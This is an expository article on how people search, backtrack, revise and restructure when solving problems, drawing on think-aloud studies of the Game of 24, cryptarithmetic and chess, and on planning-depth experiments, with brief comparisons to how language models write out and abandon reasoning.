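# How people backtrack and revise their thinking, and how language models compare

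## What search, backtracking and revision mean

In cognitive science, problem solving means getting from a current situation to a desired one when the way there is not obvious. People rarely get there directly. They try something, notice that it fails, and respond to the failure. Researchers describe this response in two ways. In search with backtracking, the solver builds an answer piece by piece and, when one attempt fails, goes back to an earlier point and continues differently. In revision, the solver starts with a complete but poor answer and repairs it.

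Much of the vocabulary comes from research that studied people and computers together. In the mid-1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell began writing programs that proved theorems in logic, and they later compared the steps of such programs with those of people who talked aloud while they worked. Researchers now use the same words for language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and they often write out pages of working before they answer.

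### Problem spaces and search

A problem space is the set of all the states a problem can be in, together with the moves between them. According to VanLehn's *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1988), a person needs to get three things from the instructions to form one: a starting state, moves that turn one state into another, and a test for recognising a solution. These logically determine the rest of the space, but nobody needs to have it all in mind. People can solve a puzzle several times and still misjudge how many states it has.

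Two people can also build different spaces from the same instructions. In *Human Problem Solving*, an article on the state of their theory in 1970, Simon and Newell distinguish the task as an all-knowing observer would describe it from the space in which a particular person works. VanLehn describes two people given the same puzzle, in which three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old girl imagined the crossing, and her moves were boatloads of men sailing from bank to bank. A sixty-year-old man treated the puzzle as arithmetic, reasoning that 400 pounds at 200 pounds a trip makes two trips. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, the man supposed there must be a system of ropes or something. He switched to a space like the girl's only after the experimenter told him to assume that someone had to row.

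The Game of 24 shows how search works. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which presents a search method for language models, divides a solution into three equations and lists the numbers left after each one. These numbers are the state, and a move replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient.

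Search means building a solution step by step while choosing among alternatives. For example, a player trying to make 24 from 4, 4, 6 and 8 has 19 different first moves, if subtraction always takes the smaller number from the larger. If the player starts with 4 + 4 = 8, the remaining numbers are 6, 8 and 8. None of the nine possible next moves leaves a pair that makes 24, so the player goes back to the original four numbers and tries 6 − 4 = 2, which leaves 2, 4 and 8. Then 4 + 8 = 12 leaves 2 and 12, and 2 × 12 = 24.

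Backtracking means dropping the latest steps and resuming from an earlier state. Simon and Newell describe a solver as repeatedly choosing which state to continue from and which move to make there. For a computer program, every stored state can be just another candidate, but people seem to distinguish new states from old ones. VanLehn observes that people see continuing from the newest state as normal progress and returning to an old one as a failure, so he divides human search into a "proceed" strategy and a "backup" strategy.

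Few players would check all nine continuations of 6, 8 and 8 before giving up on those numbers. Leaving a branch of possibilities unexamined is called pruning, and people rely on it heavily when they search. Simon and Newell estimated that people thinking aloud consider about ten states a minute, so even a space of a few thousand states is in practice too large for them to search in full. But a player who prunes on a hunch will sometimes discard the branch that contains the answer.

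In the example, the player had made only one move, so backtracking one step was the same as restarting, which means abandoning the whole attempt and beginning again from the first state. The two differ after a second move. If the player follows 6 − 4 = 2 with 4 × 8 = 32, that leaves 2 and 32, which can't make 24. Backtracking one step keeps the 2 and lets the player try 4 + 8 instead. Restarting discards the 2, even though it was useful.

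That loss grows quickly with the length of the problem. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026), a mathematical study of how language models should spend their computing time, gives a simple case. A path has *n* steps, and each attempt at a step has an even chance of succeeding or reaching a dead end. A solver who can return to the last good state needs two attempts per step on average, or 2*n* in all, while one who cannot return completes the path with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten steps, the solver who can backtrack needs about 20 attempts, while one who can only restart needs about a thousand runs. The calculation assumes that the solver recognises a dead end on arrival, which is often the hard part.

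### Revision

Revision, also called drafting and revising, means changing part of a complete but imperfect answer while keeping the rest. Given the same four numbers, a reviser first writes a full draft that uses all of them: (4 + 8) + (6 + 4) = 22. Changing the last plus to a minus gives (4 + 8) + (6 − 4) = 14. Changing the middle plus to a multiplication sign then gives (4 + 8) × (6 − 4) = 24.

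The first of those changes moved the result from 22 to 14, so it was 10 away from the target instead of 2. No change to a single sign would have helped, because all nine possible changes give results further from 24 than the draft's.

| Plus sign changed | to − | to × | to ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 4 + 8 | 6 | 42 | 10.5 |
| Between the brackets | 2 | 120 | 1.2 |
| In 6 + 4 | 14 | 36 | 13.5 |

A reviser who accepts only improvements is therefore stuck at 22. Simon and Newell discuss the rule of always going where one seems to be "getting warmer" under the name hill climbing. Its well-known weakness is that it can stop at a local optimum, a draft that no single change improves although a better draft exists. Closeness to 24 is a poor guide with these numbers. If the numbers and brackets stay fixed, there are 64 ways to fill in the three signs, and exactly one gives 24. The closest wrong answer,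 (4 ÷ 8) + (6 × 4) = 24.5, has all three signs wrong.

*Local Search*, a textbook section on these computer methods, describes several ways out. A program can take the best available change even when it makes matters worse. Here that means moving from 22 to 14, and the next step reaches 24, but on other problems the program can cycle through the same few drafts forever. A program can also mix in random changes, or discard the draft and begin a new one, which is the reviser's version of a restart. Simulated annealing accepts a worsening change with probability e^(−d/T), where *d* is how much worse the new draft is and *T* is a "temperature" that falls as the work goes on. If *d* is the extra distance from 24, it equals 8 for the step from 22 to 14. Once proposed, that step would be accepted about 45 percent of the time at a temperature of 10, and about three times in ten thousand at a temperature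 of 1.

Revision can also be described as search. If each state is a complete answer and each move changes one part of it, a person revising an answer is searching a space of complete answers. This is the ordinary view in computer science. In the lecture slides *Local search algorithms*, Lathrop (2020) defines the state space as a set of complete configurations. The program keeps one or a few current states and tries to improve them. So the disagreement between the two pictures is narrower than it first looks. It concerns whether a person holds part of an answer or a whole one in memory, and what the person changes when that fails.

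The difference can still greatly affect performance. Minton, Johnston and colleagues (1992) studied it in computer programs in *Minimizing Conflicts*, which grew out of work on scheduling observations for the Hubble Space Telescope. One of their test problems asks for *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. The traditional program places queens one at a time and backtracks when it runs out of safe squares. Their repair program starts with all the queens on the board, even if some attack each other, then repeatedly moves an attacked queen to where it conflicts with the fewest others. Repair was faster by orders of magnitude and solved the problem for a million queens.

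They first suspected that the repair method did better because backtracking was too systematic and spent its time searching regions that contain no solutions. To test this, they used a program that follows a random path to the end and starts over if it fails. On the queens problem, this program beat plain backtracking but did far worse than the repair method. They concluded that the repair method's advantage comes from having more information, because a complete draft, even a wrong one, exposes conflicts that a partial answer does not yet contain. They also say that the value of this information depends on the problem. The Game of 24 looks like a bad case for it. An attacked queen is visibly in the wrong place, but a total of 22 gives no hint of which sign is wrong.

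Minton and colleagues also built a program that starts from a complete draft and backtracks through possible repairs, undoing a repair when it doesn't lead to a solution. Working on a whole answer and going back to earlier states are separate features, but they can occur together, as when a novelist restores last week's version of a chapter.

### Restructuring

So far, the solver has moved within a fixed problem space. Restructuring changes how the problem itself is represented (Ohlsson, 1990, *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry*), so that different moves become available. Simon and Newell illustrate how much this can matter with a knockout tennis tournament of 109 players, in which the organisers want to pair the players so that there are as few matches as possible. The space of all possible draws is far too large to search. But if the solver instead counts the players left after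 each match, they can see that every match removes exactly one player, so any draw takes 108 matches.

In the Game of 24, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A player who has tacitly ruled out fractions will not find it by backtracking, however long they try. They may reach an impasse, where they can think of no further useful move. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, proposed that people break impasses by changing how they represent the problem. They suggested that one way people do this is by relaxing a constraint they had placed on the solution. Allowing fractions would be an example.

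The scheme of states, moves and goals fits less well when nobody can say beforehand what would count as a solution. VanLehn calls such problems ill-defined, and his example is the instruction to draw a pretty picture. Some people will not know what they are aiming at until the picture is half finished, so they have to work out what the goal requires as well as meet it. He also cites studies of a composer writing a fugue and of architects at work. "Revision" is a more natural description of this work than "search", if only because there is a draft but no fixed goal.

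### Telling the processes apart

An observer can't see the problem space itself, but can record when a complete answer first appears, where the person resumes after a failure, and how much of the earlier work the person keeps. Search, backtracking and revision also make different demands on memory, which an experimenter can test by taking away the person's paper or adding a distraction.

| Process | First complete answer | Where work resumes | What survives | What the person must remember |
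|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with backtracking | At the end of a line | At an earlier partial state | Steps made before that state | Earlier states, and the moves that failed from them |
| Revision | Early, before the repairs | At the current draft | Everything except the changed part | The current draft |
| Restart | Either early or late | At the first state, or with a new draft | None of the steps | What failed, to avoid repeating it |
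| Restructuring | Often soon after the change | In a new representation | The facts of the problem | The new way of seeing it |

Any one of these signs can mislead on its own. Suppose a player says that 4 + 8 is 12 and 6 + 4 is 10, which makes 22, then tries 6 − 4 instead and gets 14, then multiplies 12 by 2 and gets 24. Two descriptions fit everything the player said. The first is a draft followed by two revisions. The second is backtracking, in which the player went from 22 back to the state 4, 6, 12, made a 2, added it to the 12 without success, returned to the state 2, 12, and multiplied.

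Backtracking and revision differ if the player worked out 6 + 4 first and 4 + 8 second. To change the 6 + 4, a backtracker must also discard the later 4 + 8 and then redo it, while a reviser keeps it. The most informative sign is therefore whether people keep the work they did after an error when they correct it. This sign can mislead, because a person who silently redoes 4 + 8 from memory will look like someone who never discarded it.

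The choice of coding scheme can also determine in advance whether reasoning counts as search. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24. They coded what people said as a graph whose states are the numbers still available, and they acknowledge that this commits them to treating the reasoning as search.

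### Memory, paper and text that only grows

A solver can go back only to a state that is still in memory or on paper. Simon and Newell found that people who have an external record of their current state nearly always continue from it, and back up only when they are in serious trouble. The limits of short-term memory mostly determine which earlier states they can return to. Scratch paper widens the choice, as VanLehn points out, but some puzzles restrict it. Someone who has written down an earlier position of a Rubik's cube still cannot jump to it, because the cube allows only certain turns. Revising is easier because the draft stores the work so far, but a reviser who erases each change as it fails may be unable to recover a better version from several changes ago.

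In theory, a solver needs very little memory to backtrack. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that a solver that knew exactly how many more steps to expect from each state would never need to go back more than one step. It would keep the best state so far, generate a continuation, and move to it if it was better or try again from the same state if not. Real solvers can only roughly estimate how many steps remain. A state that looked good can turn out bad three moves later, and the solver then has to go back more than one step.

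Most language models cannot erase what they have written. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and add each token to the end. Suppose a model writes 4 + 4 = 8, then writes that 6, 8 and 8 don't lead to a solution, and then writes that it is going back to 4, 4, 6 and 8, as some models learn to do in training. The puzzle has returned to its first state, but the failed attempt stays in the input from which the model produces every later word. A model that revises a draft also writes the new version below the old one, and both remain in the input.

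A program outside the model has to remove the failed line of reasoning. In *Tree of Thoughts*, the program keeps the five most promising partial solutions to a Game of 24 problem at each step and has the model continue from those. The method of Azarmehr and colleagues also resumes from a saved earlier text, which doesn't include the abandoned attempt.

A human player working on paper can erase 4 + 4 = 8. They can't deliberately forget a step they hold only in mind, but they can easily lose track of it, and may well try 4 + 4 again a few minutes later without realizing they are repeating it. A repeated dead end is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning in a person, who may have forgotten the first attempt, than in a model that still has that attempt in its input.

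## Recordings of people thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, a person solves a problem while saying whatever comes to mind, and researchers use the recording to work out which steps the person took. They call the transcript a think-aloud protocol. Psychologists collected protocols from chess players as early as the late 1930s, and later from people solving logic, algebra and geometry problems. Unlike the final answer, a protocol shows the order of a person's steps, including the ones that led nowhere, though the researcher still has to decide what counts as a step.

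### From a transcript to a graph

Some of the most closely studied protocols come from cryptarithmetic puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the digits that make the sum correct. Waterman and Newell (1971) reproduce the instructions in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*. Solvers should say whatever is on their minds, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant", and the experimenter says "please talk" whenever they fall silent for more than a moment.

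One participant, S3, began with the right-hand column. Two D's make 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. After looking for other letters to work on, S3 turned to the second column. Two L's plus the carried 1 make R, so R must be odd. S3 then explained that doubling a number gives an even result and the extra 1 makes it odd.

To analyse such a protocol, the researcher first writes down the problem space. For S3, a state is everything the solver knows at a given moment, such as that T is 0 or that R is odd. The four kinds of move are working through a column, assigning a value to a letter, listing the values a letter could have, and testing whether a digit is allowed. The researcher then draws a problem behavior graph, in which boxes stand for states of knowledge and lines stand for moves. Time runs from left to right and then down the page. Each time the solver returns to an earlier state,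 the researcher draws a new box for it lower down.

The start of S3's session, slightly simplified, comes out like this:

| What S3 did | What S3 then knew | Where it goes in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Worked through column 1 | T is 0, carry 1 | First row |
| Worked through column 2 | R is odd | First row, further right |
| Worked through column 2 again | R is odd | New row, as a return to the state before column 2 |

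Waterman and Newell call the last of these a "back-up", although S3 had reached a correct conclusion and was explaining it, possibly for the experimenter's benefit. A return in the graph therefore isn't always a response to failure, and anyone counting failures has to check what the person said.

People also go back because something has failed. Waterman and Newell report that all the solvers whose cryptarithmetic protocols they had studied shared a rule. When the solvers found that a fact was contradicted, they went back to the fact it had come from and rejected that too.

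At one point in the puzzle, S3 said that the L's would have to be 3's. If so, 3 + 3 + 1 makes R equal to 7 with nothing to carry, so the two A's in the next column must add up to an even E. But in the fifth column from the right, O plus E gives O again, which works only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and there is a 1 carried in. T is already 0, so E must be 9, which is odd. A solver using this rule can trace the contradiction back from "E is even" to "nothing to carry" to "L is 3", and try L = 8 instead. R is still 7, because 8 + 8 + 1 = 17, but the carried 1 now allows E to be 9.

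A solver who does this keeps a conclusion reached after the mistake (E is 9), which strict backtracking would discard. So even in a standard example of human search, going back can look a good deal like revision.

### Working from the goal

A problem behavior graph records a solver's moves, and researchers also want to know why the solver chose them. Some choices in cryptarithmetic follow simple habits. After learning a letter's value, almost every solver looked for another column containing that letter and worked through it.

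Means-ends analysis is a more deliberate way of choosing a move. The solver compares the present state with the desired one, picks a difference, and looks for a move that would reduce it. If something prevents that move, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw built this method into a program called the General Problem Solver.

In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) recorded an active member of a college chess club thinking aloud as he chose White's move in an unfamiliar position. About nine minutes in, he pictured a checkmate with his bishop and queen on two particular squares. The bishop was well placed for this, but the queen would be hard to bring across, and he decided that one of Black's bishops was the main difficulty. He looked for a way to get rid of that bishop, considered a knight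 move, and concluded that it was fruitless.

Newell and Simon point out that means-ends analysis needs a fairly specific goal. A player who wants to put a bishop on a certain square can work on getting it there, but wanting to checkmate the opponent doesn't suggest any particular move. They expected players to use the method only in positions where they could picture a specific goal. For most of the session, this player worked forwards from the moves available to him.

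### Chess players who start again from the board

The position came from an older and much larger study. Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, then a psychology student and an active international player, asked chess players, from club players to the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, to think aloud while they chose a move. De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, counted how often they made a fresh start on a possible first move. Over 46 protocols, with thinking times of about 15 minutes, players averaged roughly nine fresh starts on only four or five different moves. Almost four starts per protocol returned to a move the player had already examined. Players re-examined at least one move in all but two protocols.

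In what De Groot called progressive deepening, a chess player returns to the same first move, follows the line further than before, and considers replies he had earlier ignored. In one protocol a master made 14 fresh starts on seven moves, and five of the 14 were on the same rook move. His early verdicts on it were "not so good" and "doesn't suit me though", and a later one was "maybe not so crazy". He looked at it once more, briefly considered two alternatives, and then played it.

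The college player did the same. In almost 17 minutes, he considered 64 positions and made 23 starts, using eight different first moves. Because he named nearly every move aloud, Newell and Simon had direct evidence that he was returning to the start.

A program using depth-first search backtracks one move at a time. If it follows a first move, the opponent's reply and a second move, and finds that the second move is bad, it returns to the position after the reply and tries another second move. It considers a different reply only when it has no second moves left to try, and a different first move only when it has no replies left. The college player instead followed a single line, with few or no side branches, until he could judge the result. Then he went back to the position on the board and started again, often with the same first move. He departed from this only towards the end, when he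 sometimes resumed from the opponent's first reply to a move he knew well.

The player restarts his analysis at each of these returns, but he remembers roughly how good each first move has turned out to be and which kinds of reply he has already considered. He goes back to the board to begin each new piece of analysis, whether the last one went well or badly. Newell and Simon proposed that he kept examining the same first move while the results were good and switched to another when they were bad, and 16 of the 21 relevant episodes fitted this rule.

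Newell and Simon explained the pattern by the limits of human memory. Depth-first search needs little memory on a computer, which has to store only the line of positions leading to the current one. A person doing the same in their head has to keep several imagined positions apart and remember what they have tried in each. Someone who always starts from the actual board has to imagine only one position at a time, and can remember it as a few changes to the board in front of them. If they lose track, they abandon the line and lose only the effort they had put into it.

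De Groot had a different explanation. Early on, a player will drop a move on slight evidence because he is only finding out what the position offers. As the decision gets closer, he wants better proof, so the moves he was quick to reject become worth another look. Players also avoid heavy calculation when they can. One master put off calculating a complicated exchange because he wouldn't need to if another move proved stronger.

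De Groot found no clear case of a player losing track of their analysis, even among the weaker players, so forgetting their place was probably not why players started again. This counts against a simple version of the memory explanation, though Newell and Simon could answer that players seldom get lost because they keep returning to the board. An experiment could test the two explanations by letting players move the pieces or take notes. If players then stepped back one move at a time, the result would favor memory, and if they still returned to the start, it would favor de Groot's account. Neither study tried this, and both explanations may be partly right.

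The counts depend on some judgement. A player who names the first move again may only be making clear which line he means, so De Groot counted a fresh start on the same move only if there was another sign, such as a pause, a general remark or a changed opinion of the position. Newell and Simon had trouble with passages where the player named one capture after another, because a capture could be the next move in the line or a correction of the last one. They found one reading that fitted the context, but admitted that real ambiguity can occur. This matters for any comparison of search with revision, because a correction can sound exactly like a next move.

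### Who abandons a failing approach

Someone working on an unfamiliar mathematics problem may not notice a reason to backtrack. The mathematician and education researcher Alan Schoenfeld studied this using videotapes of students working on such problems, often in pairs. He divided each session into reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, and plotted these activities against time.

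In *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld presents one pair's timeline as typical. The two students read the problem, quickly chose an approach, and kept at it for the full twenty minutes despite clear evidence that they were making no progress. When he asked afterwards how the approach would have helped them solve the problem, they couldn't say. In his collection of more than a hundred tapes of college and high-school students, about 60 percent of attempts followed this pattern of deciding quickly and never changing direction.

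He contrasts them with a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem. The mathematician spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem before committing to anything. He also kept commenting on his own progress, remarking for example that he didn't know exactly where to start. He initially remembered fewer of the necessary facts than most of the students did, and he had plenty of unpromising ideas. But he dropped those ideas when they didn't seem to be working, and he solved the problem, which the vast majority of the students failed to do.

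Metareasoning is monitoring one's own reasoning and deciding whether to continue, check, change course or stop. Schoenfeld tried to teach it in a college course where students spent about a third of class time working on problems in small groups. He walked around asking what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help them. At first they had no answers, but by the end of the term they were discussing these questions before he asked.

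After the course, one pair began with an approach that rested on an unfounded assumption, but they realised this within a few minutes and dropped it. Their second choice was also bad, and led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation. Then one of them said they weren't getting anywhere and proposed, "Let's start all over and forget about this." They soon found a solution. Of all the attempts Schoenfeld recorded after the course, fewer than 20 percent stuck with the first quick choice, and more succeeded than before it.

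The fall from 60 to under 20 percent is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the three questions from that of a term's practice with hard problems. The expert comparison in this account is based on a single mathematician's timeline. The pairs were also talking to each other, and a partner can object to a bad idea that someone thinking alone might not question. If anything, this makes the 60 percent figure more striking, since having a partner often didn't help.

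These timelines are better at showing when people gave up an approach than where they went next. A return from implementing to exploring could be backtracking, a restart or a revision. We know the pair restarted only because one of them said so.

### Hundreds of people playing the Game of 24

Most think-aloud studies have been small because coding the transcripts takes so long. In the largest so far, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems and entered answers with on-screen buttons. Every 20 seconds, a voice detector checked whether the person was talking enough and prompted them if not. After exclusions, 4,947 trials from 541 people remained.

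A program transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a graph. The points in the graph show the numbers still available, and the lines show arithmetic operations or subgoals. Two researchers also coded 50 trials by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. The model coded the whole set in under two hours. Its coding agreed with the researchers' less than theirs agreed with each other's, but its graphs usually captured the main path to a solution.

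People explored more operations on the trials they failed, but they also had more time on those trials, because a trial ended as soon as the player found a correct answer and otherwise ran for the full three minutes. People's sequences of two or three operations resembled one another far more than those of a program that chose legal moves at random, so people seem to share some preferences about which operations to try.

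Those preferences can keep players from finding the answer. Players solved problems that required division 20 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the other problems. Of the players who failed a division problem, 47 percent never tried dividing, as far as the transcripts show. They had pruned the branch of the search that contained the solution, and going back to the original numbers would help only if they then did something different with them.

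Wurgaft and colleagues also looked for subgoals, as when a player asks "Can I make 12?" This player is working backwards from 24, much as the chess player worked back from an imagined checkmate. Subgoals appeared in only 9 percent of trials, and most were pairs of numbers that multiply to 24. Players found the answer in 65 percent of trials with one subgoal, 53 percent with none, and 47 percent with two or more. The last two rates were not reliably different.

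This doesn't show that players should set a subgoal, because they chose for themselves when to do so. A problem that contains a 12, for example, may both suggest a subgoal and be easier to solve. The pattern was also weaker, or not statistically significant, when other language models coded the transcripts, although those models made more errors. The researchers recorded the order in which players tried operations, but they did not report how often players backtracked or how far.

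### What goes unsaid, and whether talking changes thinking

All these findings depend on how well people's words match their thoughts. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When people explain why they did something, they often give a plausible reason instead of remembering the real one. In one demonstration, people compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason.

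Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the value of a verbal report depends on what the researcher asks for. Someone who thinks aloud voices whatever they are attending to in short-term memory at that moment. Someone asked why they chose a pair of stockings may never have attended to the cause, and would then have to guess. On this view, a player who says "six times four" gives good evidence that they were considering that product, but much weaker evidence about why. S3's session contains both kinds of remark. "R has to be an odd number" reports a conclusion, but S3 might not have gone through the explanation after it when thinking silently.

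The reply doesn't help with thoughts that people never attend to or never say. Quick recognition is the most serious case. De Groot found that masters chose better moves than weaker players without calculating further ahead. The players differed most clearly in another test, in which he showed them a position for a few seconds and asked them to reproduce it. Grandmasters could do this almost perfectly. What they saw in those seconds probably determined which moves they considered, but a transcript begins only once they have something to say. It can include the moves a player examined and rejected, but it will miss most of those that never seemed worth examining.

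Players also leave out some positions they consider. Newell and Simon thought this made their counts too low, though by less than half. In the Game of 24 study, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials, almost a fifth, because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task. If some of those players had recognised the answer at once, or thought best in silence, the remaining trials would make people's reasoning look more step-by-step than it usually is.

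Talking might also change the thinking itself, and some early studies found that it did. But Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues, which found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour.

The Game of 24 study included a control group of 60 people who played without being asked to speak. They solved 53 percent of their problems, while the people who thought aloud solved 49 percent of the same ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. The silent players were also significantly faster, averaging 117.7 seconds per problem compared with 125.1. With a three-minute limit, the extra time might partly explain why the people who thought aloud solved fewer problems.

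The silent and talking players found much the same problems hard. Their success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.83 between two random halves of the talking players. Talking therefore seems mainly to slow people down. This evidence is indirect, because two groups can struggle with the same problems while approaching them differently.

### Why a search graph cannot show that people search

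Even if people said everything they thought and talking didn't change their thinking, a researcher would still have to turn their words into a search graph, which can't represent a revision. Suppose a player given the numbers 2, 3, 6 and 9 says that 9 minus 3 is 6, times 6 is 36, minus 2 is 34, and then adds, "No, take the 2 off earlier," and gets 4 times 6, which is 24. The player seems to be looking at a finished calculation, (9 − 3) × 6 − 2, and moving one part of it to make (9 − 3 − 2) × 6. In a graph whose states are the numbers still available, a coder would record this as a return from 34 to the state 2, 6, 6, followed by a different move. The coder would be following the rules correctly but recording a revision as backtracking.

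Researchers in this tradition have been open about the assumption. Waterman and Newell acknowledge that their graphs may seem arbitrary and say the graphs derive from a particular theory of problem solving. They hoped a computer would one day make the coding more objective by applying fixed rules in place of human judgement. Wurgaft and colleagues have now come close to that, but a program that applies the same rules to 5,000 transcripts still builds the assumption into every one. Wurgaft and colleagues mention one remark that their scheme couldn't represent, "There has to be some multiplication here," which describes part of an answer without making a move.

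So these graphs alone can't show that people search rather than revise. They are still useful for questions that assume people search, such as which operations people neglect. De Groot's finding is more secure because he heard players name the same first move again and again, which doesn't depend on drawing a graph.

Researchers could probably run a fairer test with the Game of 24 recordings. The program told players when an answer was wrong and let them continue, so some trials contain a complete failed answer followed by more work. Researchers could compare that answer with the next complete one to see whether the player kept the parts worked out after the mistake, as someone revising the answer would.

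## Planning tasks that show how far people look ahead

A chess player who sits in silence for a minute may be following a long line of moves that a think-aloud recording will miss. Planning studies instead rely on what people do. Planning here means imagining the results of possible actions before choosing one, and planning depth is the number of steps ahead a person considers. Researchers design tasks in which someone who looks two steps ahead should choose differently from someone who looks five steps ahead, then observe people's choices.

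A task with two options at each of eight steps has 256 possible sequences, and one with thirty options at each of four steps has 810,000. These studies therefore examine which branches people prune and when they stop looking ahead.

### Inferring a search from choices

Researchers usually start with a model, a computer program that plans in a particular way and has a few adjustable numbers, such as how many steps ahead it looks. At each decision, the model gives every option a probability, higher for those it rates better. Researchers adjust the numbers to make a person's actual choices as probable as possible, then do the same with rival models. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit almost any set of choices, so researchers either penalise the extra numbers or test the model on choices left out of the fitting.

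Suppose one button wins 20 pence and then loses 20, while another loses 20 and then wins 140. A model of someone who looks one step ahead predicts that they will press the first button, and a two-step model predicts the second. If a person presses the second button nine times out of ten, the two-step model fits those choices far better.

This shows that the second step mattered to the person, but not how they took it into account. One three-move task has only eight possible routes, but someone could examine the positions along them in more than 2.7 billion sequences. Researchers therefore also use response times, eye movements or mouse clicks, which can show some of what happened before the choice.

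### Stopping at a large loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied pruning in 46 volunteers, who learned to move between six boxes on a screen. Two buttons led from each box to two others, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. On each trial, people were told how many moves they had, from two to eight, and tried to find the sequence with the best total. Half the time, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing results in between.

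Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. The largest gain was 140 pence in every group. People in the 140 group could always do equally well by avoiding the large loss, so they lost nothing by ignoring the moves that came after it. In the other groups, the best sequence sometimes included the large loss. For example, losing 70 pence and then winning 140 leaves a person 70 pence ahead.

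In the researchers' model, a person who imagines a move has some probability *s* of looking no further and treating the rest as worth nothing:

value of a move = its immediate result + (1 − *s*) × value of the best continuation

The model has one value of *s* for large losses and another for all other moves. If *s* is 0.6 after a large loss, losing 70 and then winning 140 has a value of −70 + (1 − 0.6) × 140 = −14. A person who values it this way would prefer a route that loses 10 in total.

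A model that assumed people always looked ahead to the last move predicted 77 percent of their choices. The best model predicted 91 percent. It included both the probabilities that people would stop looking ahead and a learned liking for boxes that had often led to rewards. That liking could mislead people. With one move left, about 40 percent of the time they chose a box that lost 20 pence over one that won 20 pence, apparently because the losing box usually led to something good.

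For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. This probability was no lower in the groups where stopping cost people money. Huys and colleagues therefore concluded that this pruning is a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort.

People might instead have considered what came after the loss but given losses more weight than gains. Someone who treats a loss of 100 as if it were 240 will value losing 100 and then winning 140 at −100 (−240 + 140), the same value as for someone who never considers the win. The researchers tested this by allowing gains and losses to have different weights in the model. People gave losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained.

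The formula would also be the same for a person who always looks to the end but gives everything after a large loss 40 percent of its proper weight, and this ambiguity is harder to remove. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people neglect what comes after a large loss than that they stop thinking when they reach it. The formula doesn't give the order in which people consider the branches, so it can't show whether they go back one step after abandoning a sequence or start again.

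### Planning depth and expertise

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the long-running debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. De Groot's comparison of chess masters with weaker players favours the first view. Because chess is difficult to model, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The game still has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

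Their model scores a position by counting patterns that could lead to four in a row. It uses best-first search, which always extends the line that currently looks best. In one illustration, two possible first moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the opponent's replies to the first move and finds one that lowers that move's score to 0.3, so it switches to the second. If the second move's score also drops far enough, the model can resume the first line where it left off. De Groot's players, by contrast, kept starting again from the position on the board. The model also prunes moves with low scores and randomly overlooks some patterns, as an inattentive player might.

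The researchers fitted the model to the moves of 40 people playing one another, and it correctly predicted about 41 percent of the moves left out of the fitting. With parameters estimated only from people's choices, the model also partly predicted how long those choices took (the average correlation was 0.35). In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares players looked at resembled the squares in the model's search, with an average correlation of 0.54. The eye movements support the model but don't establish how people choose, because a player may look at a square that seems promising without imagining a sequence of moves through it.

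Thirty people then played for five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, or about one step in total. Their average rating on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't looking further ahead simply by taking longer. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

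Looking further ahead doesn't always help. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned more deeply but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit.

Deeper search and better pattern recognition may both contribute to expertise. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognise these patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Their results are also easier to reconcile with de Groot's if players improve for different reasons at different skill levels. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, cites a proposal that novices become experts by searching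 better, and then become grandmasters by recognising patterns better.

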